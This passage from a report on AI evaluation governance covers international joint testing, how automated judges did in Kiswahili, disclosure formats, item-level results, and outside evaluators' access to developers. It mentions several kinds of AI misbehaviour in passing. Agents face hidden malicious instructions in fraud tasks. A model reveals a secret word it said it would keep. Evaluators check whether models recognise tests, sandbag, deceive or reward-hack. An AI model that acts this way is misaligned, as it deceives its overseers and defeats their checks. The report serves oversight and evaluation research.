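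| July 2025 | Agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information; hacking | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU | Wrote ten fraud tasks; translated, marked and analysed Kiswahili; helped analyse the hacking tests | Translated, marked and analysed Farsi; helped analyse the hacking tests |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the multilingual part of the February exercise. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the marking guide and led the analysis. Kenyan staff marked the Kiswahili responses and found failures that a simple count of refusals might miss. In one, a model said it wouldn't reveal a secret word but revealed it anyway.

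Kenya had more influence on the July exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Kenya's ten fraud tasks came with simulated tools and mentioned Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and its payment service M-Pesa. Other institutes translated the tasks, so Kenya's examples of fraud became part of the test in every language, although the Hindi version replaced Safaricom and M-Pesa with Airtel and Airtel Money. But Singapore ran the tasks and led the analysis, and Kenya did not set the scoring rules.

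Neither Canada nor Kenya is recorded as running a model in any of the three exercises, though Canada is far richer. Canada also contributed no new tasks, so it had less design authority than Kenya. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office all ran models without leading an exercise. The AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in July, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

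National income therefore doesn't explain who ran the models. It may still affect what an institute can do afterwards, because Canada could more easily pay to rerun a test. Adan and colleagues point out that the documents can't show whether either country chose its role.

Adan and colleagues also find that the leaders ran the models in every exercise, but this depends on who counts as a leader. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan as a co-leader of the July exercise. Adan and colleagues classify Japan as a contributor with no recorded model runs. If the Australian account is right, Japan co-led an exercise without running its models.

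Secrecy didn't prevent Kenya from running the February multilingual test itself. Both models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, had public weights, and Singapore released the prompts and metrics through an open-source toolkit. Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence in the test as "none", partly because they found no documented right to repeat it. That rating seems too harsh, since anyone with enough computing power could rerun much of the test. The July test of fraud and leaks is harder to repeat, because the report doesn't name the two models that acted as agents, and one of them had closed weights.

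### How automated scoring performed in Kiswahili

In the July exercise, two other language models judged whether each agent had handled its tasks safely, and human annotators checked their judgments. One model disagreed with Kenya's annotators on 37.7% of the Kiswahili tasks, and the other on 41.6%. For Farsi, which Canada annotated, the figures were 22% and 27%.

The Kiswahili result is worse than it sounds because the annotators passed only about 35% of the agents' attempts, so a judge that failed every attempt without reading it would have disagreed with them about 35% of the time. Excluding attempts that the annotators couldn't classify would raise that figure slightly. Some cases were hard to judge because a file was missing, or because an agent asked for more information instead of refusing. But in most languages the judges were more lenient than people, so an institute that relied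 on them alone could easily overestimate how safe the agents were.

Adan and colleagues observe that the automated judges performed worst in the languages of participants with the least control, but don't claim that lack of control caused this. Other results suggest it didn't. The judges also did badly in Hindi, even though Singapore annotated the Hindi and had control over the test. In the February exercise, which Japan co-led, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, and no more than 5% for Kiswahili.

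The judge's skill in the language and the difficulty of the task probably matter more. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 95% agreement between an AI judge and a native Swahili speaker on a simpler task that included comparing the meanings of English and Swahili phrases. Even on that task, the judge treated "they're still learning" as similar to a Swahili phrase meaning "it is just childishness", which the native speaker found harsher.

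Kenya's staff could identify the judges' errors without running any models, because they had the full record of what each agent did. They would have needed more authority to change the judges' instructions and have the whole test rescored.

### The argument for democratic and local evaluation

*The Benchmark Trap* goes further and argues that current benchmarking is a form of structural injustice. It draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary practices can oppress people even when nobody intends harm. It finds four of her five "faces of oppression" in benchmarking:

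- **Exploitation:** many researchers work to raise scores on popular tests, but large companies are best placed to profit from the improvements.
- **Marginalisation:** the field overlooks researchers who can't afford to compete or who work on languages that popular tests ignore.
- **Powerlessness:** users have to rely on scores they can't check or contest, and even skilled researchers work towards targets they didn't set.
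- **Cultural imperialism:** one group's idea of a correct or harmful answer passes for a neutral standard.

These problems can reinforce one another. If most questions on a popular test are about Western facts, paying for data from other regions does little to raise a company's score, so its next model may serve people in those regions less well. According to the article, the injustice is avoidable because powerful companies could change these practices and haven't.

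As a remedy, the article proposes evaluation that is democratic, local and recurring. People with different perspectives would debate what a test should measure. Each test would apply to a particular use in a particular place, and evaluators would repeat it as circumstances and values changed. Regulators would provide venues where people could contest decisions. The article doubts that voting sites such as Chatbot Arena are democratic in this sense, because users can only choose between answers in a fixed format, and companies use their votes to improve commercial products.

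The article makes a good case that benchmarks depend on contestable choices. It cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or none. But experts in measurement could fix many of those definitions without public debate. The article also doesn't explain who would take part in the debates or how they would settle disagreements. It concedes that science needs some shared standards but doesn't specify which decisions should be local.

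### The case for central expert testing

Cost is one reason to let a few expert institutes run the tests. The hacking part of the July exercise had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Testing one model under one set of conditions could therefore use up to about 3 billion tokens, or up to about 27 billion if nine institutes each ran the test. At a 2024 workshop, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford called cost a significant barrier to evaluation, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025).

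Central testing also makes results easier to compare. The July exercise included 13 fraud tasks in which an agent came across a hidden malicious instruction. Kenyan annotators passed one agent on all 13 tasks in Kiswahili and the other on none. Japanese annotators passed the two agents on 23% and 15% of the tasks in Japanese. The agents may have behaved differently in the two languages, or the annotators may have applied different standards.

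The February exercise gives more reason to trust local annotators. When a model's response in English got a different verdict from its response in another language, the content of the responses explained the difference more than 80% of the time. In future exercises, every institute could mark the same sample of English responses to show how strict each one is.

Security is the best reason to limit participation in tests for dangerous abilities. If ten institutes held the same set of secret questions and each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon should probably involve only a few vetted experts. But security can't justify central control of the February multilingual exercise, because its models and prompts were public.

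These are good reasons for one institute to run a test, but it doesn't have to choose the harms or the scoring rules alone. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and that organisers check automated judges in every language. They also want participants to be able to publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped build. All of this can be done with central testing and should cost little compared with the tests. Giving every participant its own computing power and direct access to models, as they also propose, would cost more, so organisers could start with participants that want to rerun a disputed result.

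### When participants changed the criteria

Government institutes have already changed how the joint tests work. During the February exercise, they added an "N.A." label for responses that didn't fit the existing categories. Japan's team pointed out that seeing the automated verdicts might influence annotators, so in July Singapore kept those verdicts apart from the main marking sheet. The first instructions for the July judges listed only ways to fail, and the judges sometimes flagged successful outcomes as failures. The organisers then also defined what counted as a pass.

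Other suggestions had less effect on the main results. France wrote a simpler prompt for the automated judges but tested it separately. Canada objected that some prompts in the February exercise didn't test for harmful behaviour under Canadian law. One involved copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016. Canada urged the organisers to consider local law in future.

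All of these suggestions came from government institutes, and people outside government have had less success. New York City requires companies that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias by race, ethnicity and sex. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the National Academies workshop that advocates had asked why the audits didn't also cover disability, and were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said at the same workshop that even projects that involve frontline workers and community members rarely let them help design the measures.

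That a harm is hard to measure is a poor reason to leave it out. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind argued at the workshop that evaluators should prioritise risks by their potential impact on vulnerable people and large groups. She suggested interviews, surveys and user testing for harms that are hard to score. An auditor could first ask disabled applicants where a hiring tool had failed them, then use their answers to decide what to measure.

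## What developers and evaluators can publish about a test

Outsiders can criticise a test if those who ran it publish enough about it. Developers and evaluators can disclose that they ran a test, how they ran it, how the model did on each question, and the questions themselves. Each disclosure lets critics check something more and brings a different risk.

| What they disclose | What a critic can then check | What the publisher risks |
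|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | Whether a result is missing | Awkward questions about results it left out |
| How they ran it | Whether two scores are comparable and whether the settings suit the claim | Showing rivals its prompting techniques, or attackers its methods |
| Results for each question | Whether the average is right and which questions drive it | Leaking questions or answers through the model's responses |
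| The questions and answers | Whether each answer is correct and each question measures the intended ability | Contamination, or helping someone do harm |

The easiest fact to disclose about a test is that it took place, and disclosing it does the most to expose selective reporting. A company that publishes only the benchmarks its model won would look less impressive if it also had to list the others it ran. The list is useful only if it is complete, so the company should register each test before it sees the result. If registering tests publicly might reveal an unreleased product, the company could file the list with a third party and publish it at launch.

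### Audit Cards

Most reporting formats deal with how evaluators ran a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the context that technical reports tend to leave out. The researchers drew it from 25 earlier papers and refined it in interviews with ten experts. Evaluators who use the card justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. They also fill in six kinds of information. The researchers looked for these six in 20 reports on frontier models issued between October 2023 and February 2025.

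| Feature | What the card covers | What the 20 reports gave |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluated | Expertise and background | 12 gave expertise, 3 gave background |
| What they evaluated | Scope, purpose, type of test, plans to repeat it, and when the findings expire | All gave some account of scope; none gave expiry conditions |
| How they evaluated it | Set-up, why the tasks stand for the ability, how to read the scores | All gave at least a general overview |
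| Access and resources | Type of model access, computing power, time and money | 7 gave some of this |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 3 gave some of this |
| Review | Independent checks, contact details, a way to correct errors, a plain summary | 6 described some review, 5 offered a way to send corrections |

No report got full marks for access or integrity. The three that addressed integrity tended to describe contracts with the people who provided human scores for comparison, rather than the evaluators' own terms. These gaps matter most when an evaluator reports finding nothing dangerous. That result means little after three days with a model whose safeguards were on, compared with three months in which she could switch them off.

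Of 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, only eight called for reporting on integrity and two on access. None of the six company policies covered access. In the interviews, one expert blamed gaps in reporting on a lack of time and a belief that technical details are enough to show an evaluation's quality. Others pointed out that developers decide whether outside evaluators get access to a closed model, which may make evaluators reluctant to publish the terms of that access.

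Staufer and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report described the evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. An evaluator who admitted that there was no independent review and explained why could get full marks for that item. This is a sensible way to reward candour, but a report can score well even if the evaluation was poor.

### Evaluation Cards and Every Eval Ever

Every Eval Ever is a shared data format and public repository for test results. Each record can state whether the developer, a third party or both ran the test. It can also include the prompt template, the reasoning setting, the maximum answer length and the settings that control how much a model's answers vary. Evaluators can submit overall scores or results for each question, and converters translate the output of three common test harnesses, so nobody has to copy figures by hand. According to the EvalEval Coalition's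 *Introducing Evaluation Cards*, the format comes from a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI.

The same group combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models to produce Evaluation Cards. It based the cards on 730 recommendations from 52 papers, which it sorted into five categories:

- **Design:** the test's goals, what it measures, evidence that it measures this, and any ethical issues.
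- **Before the run:** the protocol, scoring rules, held-back questions, pilot runs and checks for contamination.
- **During the run:** logs, safeguards and differences between runs.
- **Lifecycle:** who can get the data and who maintains the test.
- **Publication:** what the evaluators report and what others need to repeat the work.

The public cards cover only part of this list. Items such as pilot runs and advance commitments belong in separate registers that a card can link to, so readers can't tell from the card alone whether an evaluator chose a threshold after seeing the score.

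A card also links each headline score to the exact test behind it. For example, a reader who sees GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" can find that this was its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, as run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Warnings show whether basic settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether it is comparable with others.

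In June 2026, *Evaluation Cards* applied these checks to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where developers and third parties had reported comparable results, third parties supplied 16.6% of the settings and developers supplied none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.

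The database may count some information as missing even though it exists elsewhere, for example when a company has described its settings in a long PDF that nobody has converted. Still, the figures show how little a reader can find in one place. For 98.2% of the model–benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had no second score to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

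Developers and evaluators also need a way to correct the scores they publish. Anyone can flag a wrong number on the Evaluation Cards site by supplying a source, and the EvalEval Coalition keeps a record of corrections. Developers sometimes correct their own reports, as Anthropic did with its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The card appeared in May with wrong figures for a test of how the models handle impossible coding tasks. Anthropic published the right figures in another document in August and fixed the card in September. The change log makes this easy to trace, but in the four weeks between those corrections, a reader who opened only the card would still have seen the wrong numbers.

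### Transparency indices

An index that grades companies on how much they disclose puts pressure on those that disclose little. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score was 17 points lower than in 2024 but four points higher than in 2023. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's fell by 37 points, while IBM and the enterprise AI company Writer improved. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

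The index depends partly on companies' cooperation, which has declined. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices. In 2025 only 30% did, and the researchers had to collect public information on six companies themselves. Some of the fall in scores may therefore reflect companies' refusal to answer questions, in addition to any information they stopped publishing. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than industry-wide incentives. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on data, compute and other inputs, which suggests that customers can create an incentive to disclose.

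### What results for each question reveal

An average score doesn't show which questions the model got wrong, even when evaluators publish every setting. Every benchmark run produces this information, but evaluators routinely discard it after calculating the average, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). The paper argues that they should normally publish a record for each item (a question or task), containing the question, the exact input and settings, the model's response and the score it received.

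Suppose two models each get six out of ten on a test:

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, online for years | 4 | 3 |
| 5–8, newly written | 1 | 3 |
| 9, where the official answer is wrong | 1 | 0 |
| 10, where the answer is a number | 0 | 0 |
| **Published score** | **6** | **6** |
| **Corrected score** | **5** | **8** |

The answer key was wrong on question 9, so Model B lost the mark for a correct answer, while Model A gave the same wrong answer as the key and got the mark. On question 10, the scoring software rejected Model B's answer of "1,000" because it accepted only "1000". Once a critic corrects both errors, Model B leads by three marks.

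Model A's marks also suggest contamination. It answered all four old questions correctly but only one of the four new ones. Five correct answers spread at random across those eight questions would include all four old ones about 7% of the time (4 in 56). Model B did equally well on both groups, which is some evidence that the new questions aren't harder. Model A's wrong answer on question 9 is another clue, because a model that had memorised the key would make the same mistake. The test is too short to prove contamination, but these results give a critic specific answers to investigate.

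With results from many models, critics can find suspicious questions before reading them. They calculate each question's difficulty, which is the average share of its marks that the models earned, and its discrimination, which is the correlation between the models' marks on that question and their totals on all the others. A good question should have a positive correlation, because stronger models should usually do better on it.

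*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports the correlation between models' results on each question and their results on the rest of the test, using 66 models and 567 questions from MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. One question had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. Such a question may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer. But with 66 models, a correlation between about −0.24 and 0.24 could easily be chance, so a low correlation is a reason to review a question but not enough reason to delete it.

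The data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. In one part of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks, a model is told, for example, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and it must say what Emily is afraid of. These questions are meant to test deduction. But when the researchers grouped 1,000 of them by which models got them right, questions with the same correct answer largely ended up together. One group contained only questions whose answer was "sheep", and in another the answer was nearly always "wolf". A model that tends to guess "wolf", perhaps because people fear wolves, would do well on the second group without deducing anything.

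These methods need results from more models than one developer has, so the researchers built a shared repository called OpenEval. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Evaluators can contribute responses they have already generated, but they have to convert and check the data. Someone also has to keep paying for the repository, and transcripts from agents take time to review for passwords, personal details and attack methods.

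Question-level results also help readers judge small differences between models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly might not be better. The same two scores and intervals can be stronger or weaker evidence of a real difference, depending on which questions each model missed. If the rival got the same 83 right plus four more, all four disagreements favoured it, and equally good models would produce a result that one-sided about one time in eight. If the rival got 14 questions right that the first model missed, but missed ten that the first model got right, equally good models would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

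### How much of a test to publish

The ISED guidance makes openness the default. Evaluators should publish at least a test's purpose, method, model settings, limitations and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold dangerous data, attack methods that would help malicious users, and questions that developers might train on. How much they share should depend on the audience. For example, after testing whether a model can be tricked into giving attack instructions, an evaluator might publish a general description, give a government institute the methods, and show the developer the exact weaknesses it needs to fix. If the questions must stay private, the evaluator should still explain how experts wrote and checked them, perhaps with harmless examples.

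Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, go further in protecting questions. They argue that test makers should be open about procedures, governance and checks on validity, but not about questions still in use. In their model, a benchmark's validity *B* is the sum, over all its questions, of

*ω* × *φ*(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

Here *ω* is a question's weight, *θ* its difficulty and *c* the ability of the best models. The function *φ* is highest when difficulty matches ability, because a question that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between models. Exposure, *z*, runs from 0 for a question developers know nothing about to 1 for one they have fully trained for. Random error in the scores is proportional to 1/*B*. If exposure rises from 0 to 0.5 on every question, validity halves and random error doubles.

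Esposito and Zhang then assume in their model that publishing questions raises exposure, and that publishing procedures makes test makers more accountable and so helps them keep the test valid. They conclude that the two kinds of openness have opposite effects. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, which leave out the main benefit of publishing questions, that outsiders can find mistakes. With that benefit included, the net effect of publishing questions would be the gain from corrections minus the loss from exposure, which could be positive or negative.

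Their evidence on the cost of replacing questions is pay data for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. The premium over pay in their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for people doing the hardest quarter of tasks than for people doing the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that good, hard questions are expensive to replace once they leak, but it doesn't show how quickly published questions lose their value.

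Sound procedures also let some bad questions through. Experts reviewed the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but the item-level data show that some still failed to separate strong models from weak ones. The share that failed was smaller than in MMLU, which suggests that the review helped, although different sets of models took the two tests. FutureHouse found contradicted answers in Humanity's Last Exam by checking individual questions, which it could not have done with only a description of the review process.

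Supporters of item-level releases answer the worry about contamination by arguing that developers can remove test questions from their training data more easily if they know what the questions are. This is true, but outsiders usually can't check that a developer has removed them. The supporters' stronger reply is to accept that evaluators may hold some questions back, show them only to approved reviewers or release them after a fixed delay. Esposito and Zhang object only to publishing questions that are still in use, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how long questions should stay private and who may read them in the meantime.

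ISED proposes holding back part of a test, much as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, and comparing models' scores on the public and private parts. For a model that scores about 60% on a 1,000-question test, the gap between the two scores would have to be about eight percentage points to reach twice its standard error if evaluators held back 200 questions, and about six if they held back 500. But a developer could train on imitations of the public questions. If the private questions are similar, both scores would rise and the gap might not reveal the training. ISED says that evaluators may therefore need to withhold a large share of the questions, and that they still disagree about how much.

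For most tests, evaluators could keep the questions private while the test is in use but publish each model's marks for every question under a code number. Critics could then compare models question by question straight away. Independent reviewers would read the private questions, and critics would have to rely on them to find wrong answers. When the test is retired, evaluators would release the questions and all the models' responses. Evaluators would also need to stop developers from copying questions that reach the developers' servers during a test, which is the aim of sealed question sets.

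Evaluators who are allowed to withhold dangerous details can abuse that right by also hiding embarrassing ones. ISED largely leaves evaluators to judge what to withhold. Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive information, which is better than silently omitting it because readers can see that something is missing and ask why. An evaluator could also give a reason for each redaction and let an independent reviewer see the full text.

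### Whether templates lead to useful disclosure

Companies can fill in every field of a template without revealing anything useful. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI model developers and could directly verify only 21% from the accompanying material. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete method descriptions and missing information about the evaluation's context.

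Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims from model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, and from reports by HELM, a public benchmarking project. About 38% of the claims were well supported, but only 26% of the safety claims were. Both studies used their own scoring rules, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both found that readers often can't check the claims in these documents.

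More specific questions in reporting templates would solve part of the problem. A company can answer a request to describe its testing process by writing that it "tested the model extensively", but if it is asked how many attempts it allowed per task, it has to give a number or leave a visible gap. Every Eval Ever works well for such facts, and so do the parts of an Audit Card on who paid for the work and how long it took. Assumptions and limitations are harder to reduce to a number or a checkbox, and ISED warns that rigid templates may encourage companies to game them.

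Specific answers can still be false. A company might report ten attempts per task when it made 50 and kept the best ten. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that a card can't prevent this and that other industries rely on formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. Brundage and colleagues add that public disclosure can't settle many safety questions, because some details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. A precise answer is more useful than a vague one, because an auditor who later sees the logs can prove it wrong if it is false.

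## What access outside evaluators get inside a company

Frontier developers have begun to show some of their private records to outside evaluators, but each developer still decides which evaluators get access, what they may see and for how long.

### What each kind of access lets evaluators check

| Access | A claim that evaluators need it to check |
|---|---|
| The public product | The safeguards that customers get will stop ordinary misuse |
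| A version without safeguards | The model is unable to do something dangerous and isn't just refusing |
| Internal activity | The model didn't recognise a test and keep quiet about it |
| Weights, with permission to retrain | A thief couldn't bring out dangerous abilities with a little extra training |
| Training records | Training didn't reward the model for deceiving people |
| Interviews with staff | Employees have no serious doubts that the company's documents leave out |

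Evaluators with deep access still need to test the public product. Companies often run filters alongside a model, and studying the weights alone won't show whether those filters work.

Charnock and colleagues use the term "grey-box access" for a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only read outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 attempts and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. If she can see the probabilities, she can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. But she has to know which answer to look for, and the model might word it in many other ways.

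Interviews with employees also help, because evaluators can request a document only if they know it exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Evaluators who test only the public product can easily miss a dangerous ability (a false negative). The model may refuse the task, and limits on how fast they can send requests may leave them with too few attempts to draw a conclusion. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces such misses. Evaluators can see more of what a model can do when its safeguards are off. If they can also read its written reasoning, they have a better chance of telling whether it failed at a task, refused it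 or held back. A developer's own test results also help, because outsiders can see which dangers it never tested for and whether its thresholds make sense.

More access, especially more time, can also reduce false positives, in which evaluators conclude that a model is more dangerous than it is. If evaluators run 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of getting at least one. If they repeat every test that raised an alarm and count only those that raise it again, the chance falls to about 5%. But this rule also discards some real findings, because a test that detects a real danger 80% of the time will detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time. Evaluators therefore need enough time to investigate why two runs disagree.

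Outside evaluators have often had very little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues put assessments of more than 20 working days at the long end of their scale, which gives evaluators time to design new tests for a particular model and fix the ones that go wrong.

The researchers combine these options into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 adds a partial view of the model's internals and substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for even larger jumps or when a release decision depends on the results. By that last criterion, a developer that says it uses outside tests to help decide whether to release a model should offer AL3.

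They also match the levels to phrases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and "best practice" corresponds to AL1, the lowest level. A company could therefore claim to follow best practice without letting evaluators see anything inside its model.

Charnock and colleagues based their scheme on published research, company reports and discussions with experts. These sources give good reason to expect fewer errors when evaluators have more access, but they don't show how many fewer.

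### How companies can share access securely

Access that helps evaluators can also help thieves and attackers. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who can retrain the model and inspect the software that screens its requests may learn how to get past its safeguards, and an attacker could use that knowledge if it leaked.

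Charnock and colleagues recommend managing such risks with methods from other industries. Besides the reading rooms, activity logs and temporary accounts described earlier, a company can divide sensitive duties among several people, escort visitors, and keep outside devices off its wireless network. These measures take staff time, so the researchers suggest appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation. They think the benefits might outweigh the burden because companies often arrange outside assessments voluntarily. But that shows only that companies found the access they chose to give worthwhile, and they might judge deeper access differently.

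The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran three workshops on the problem in late 2025. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on these and on consultations with individual experts, 39 people in all. They identified seven security risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
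- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of private material
- compromised login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The taskforce rated how severe each risk is for six types of access, which range from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. It then matched the risks to technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assigned each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. Its principles include limiting evaluators to what they need to see, making access expire, and assuming when planning that a breach will happen.

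The ratings are indicative and come largely from expert judgement, so they don't measure how often evaluators leak secrets. Google supported the project and staff from frontier developers took part, which is a reason to check whether the group overstated some risks. But the method makes it harder for a company to use security as a blanket excuse for refusing access. For example, the risk of weight theft is no reason to refuse an interview with an engineer, because an interview doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights.

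### What developers want outsiders to do

The Frontier Model Forum, the alliance of frontier developers, described three functions of third-party assessment in a report of August 2025.

The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check work the developer has already done. They might rerun its tests, review whether those tests measure the right thing, or examine the whole argument leading from the test results to the decision to release the model. For instance, a reviewer might notice that a biology test measures textbook knowledge instead of the ability to make a weapon. To rerun a test properly, outsiders need nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Forum concedes are often difficult to get.

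Outsiders who assess robustness choose their own methods to test whether the developer's conclusion still holds. They may attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. Outsiders can also supplement the developer's work with expertise or staff it lacks, such as a specialist who designs a test for a narrow field.

Supplementation can improve a developer's tests considerably, but it doesn't give the public an independent check on them. A company that reports working with ten outside groups may have hired all ten to help its own team. For confirmation, the Forum acknowledges that reviewers who work from documents learn how a company meant its safeguards to operate, which may differ from how they operate in practice.

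The Forum's members want to involve outsiders "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. This is sensible for a company that wants to spend its testing budget well, but it lets the company decide when it gets checked. Evaluators have tried to set firmer terms.

### AEF-1 and a test inside OpenAI

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets conditions for access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that evaluators have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on what is being evaluated, but the standard doesn't describe in detail when evaluators need each kind of access. The AI Evaluator Forum lists METR's frontier risk report of May 2026 among the standard's early uses, along with work by SecureBio and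 Transluce.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week project starting in early December 2026. Its staff will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring. The terms give a practical example of each of the four conditions.

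Transluce's team will be able to use a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that hasn't been released, and read their unedited reasoning. It will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. Because the team will see only some of the tests, it can find faults in those but can't judge whether OpenAI left out its worst ones. Transluce can ask for more and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

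**Resources.** OpenAI will provide computing power, devices and desks. Transluce and its staff won't take payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one incentive to please the company. The team still depends on OpenAI for its computers, and six weeks is a short time to examine a large set of tests.

**Analytic autonomy.** Transluce can run some of its own tests and controls what its report concludes. But each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are reasonable, though a company could also use such a veto to keep out a critic.

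**Transparency.** OpenAI will see the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may disclose whether the restrictions significantly affected its conclusions. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the unreleased model deceived its testers and the released ones didn't, Transluce would have to leave the most worrying result out of the public report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

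Transluce says plainly that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. A few weeks earlier, evaluators and researchers had asked for exactly that.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to that of its own staff. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for such arrangements, and on 18 September more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set out five conditions:

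1. Evaluators should be independent. Developers shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The company may request redactions only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
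4. Companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. This requires protection from lawsuits and funding that evaluators can count on after delivering bad news.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They should also be able to talk to staff candidly and one to one.

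Staff-level access lets evaluators find things they didn't know to ask for. For example, an engineer might mention in an internal chat that a monitoring tool has been off for a month. An evaluator who can browse the chat may come across this, while one who has to request documents by name probably won't.

The time limit on redactions is meant to stop a company from reviewing a report for so long that it releases its next model before anyone reads about the dangers of the last one. The signatories don't propose a specific number of days, so a company could still choose a limit that suits its launch schedule.

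The signatories' demand for staff-level access seems to conflict with the RUSI taskforce's principle that people should see only what they need. The two are easier to reconcile when the evaluator's assignment is clear. An evaluator who tests whether a model can write malware may not need the company's chat logs, but one who investigates how an accident happened probably does. The signatories partly allow for this by asking for access "for the purposes of their evaluations". It is harder to agree on who decides what the evaluator needs, because a company that wants to hide something has reason to define that need narrowly.

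Several signatories lead or work for organisations, including Transluce and METR, that would do this evaluating, so they have a professional interest in the outcome. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable, and the signatories say embedded evaluation shouldn't replace public disclosure or wider access for independent researchers.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

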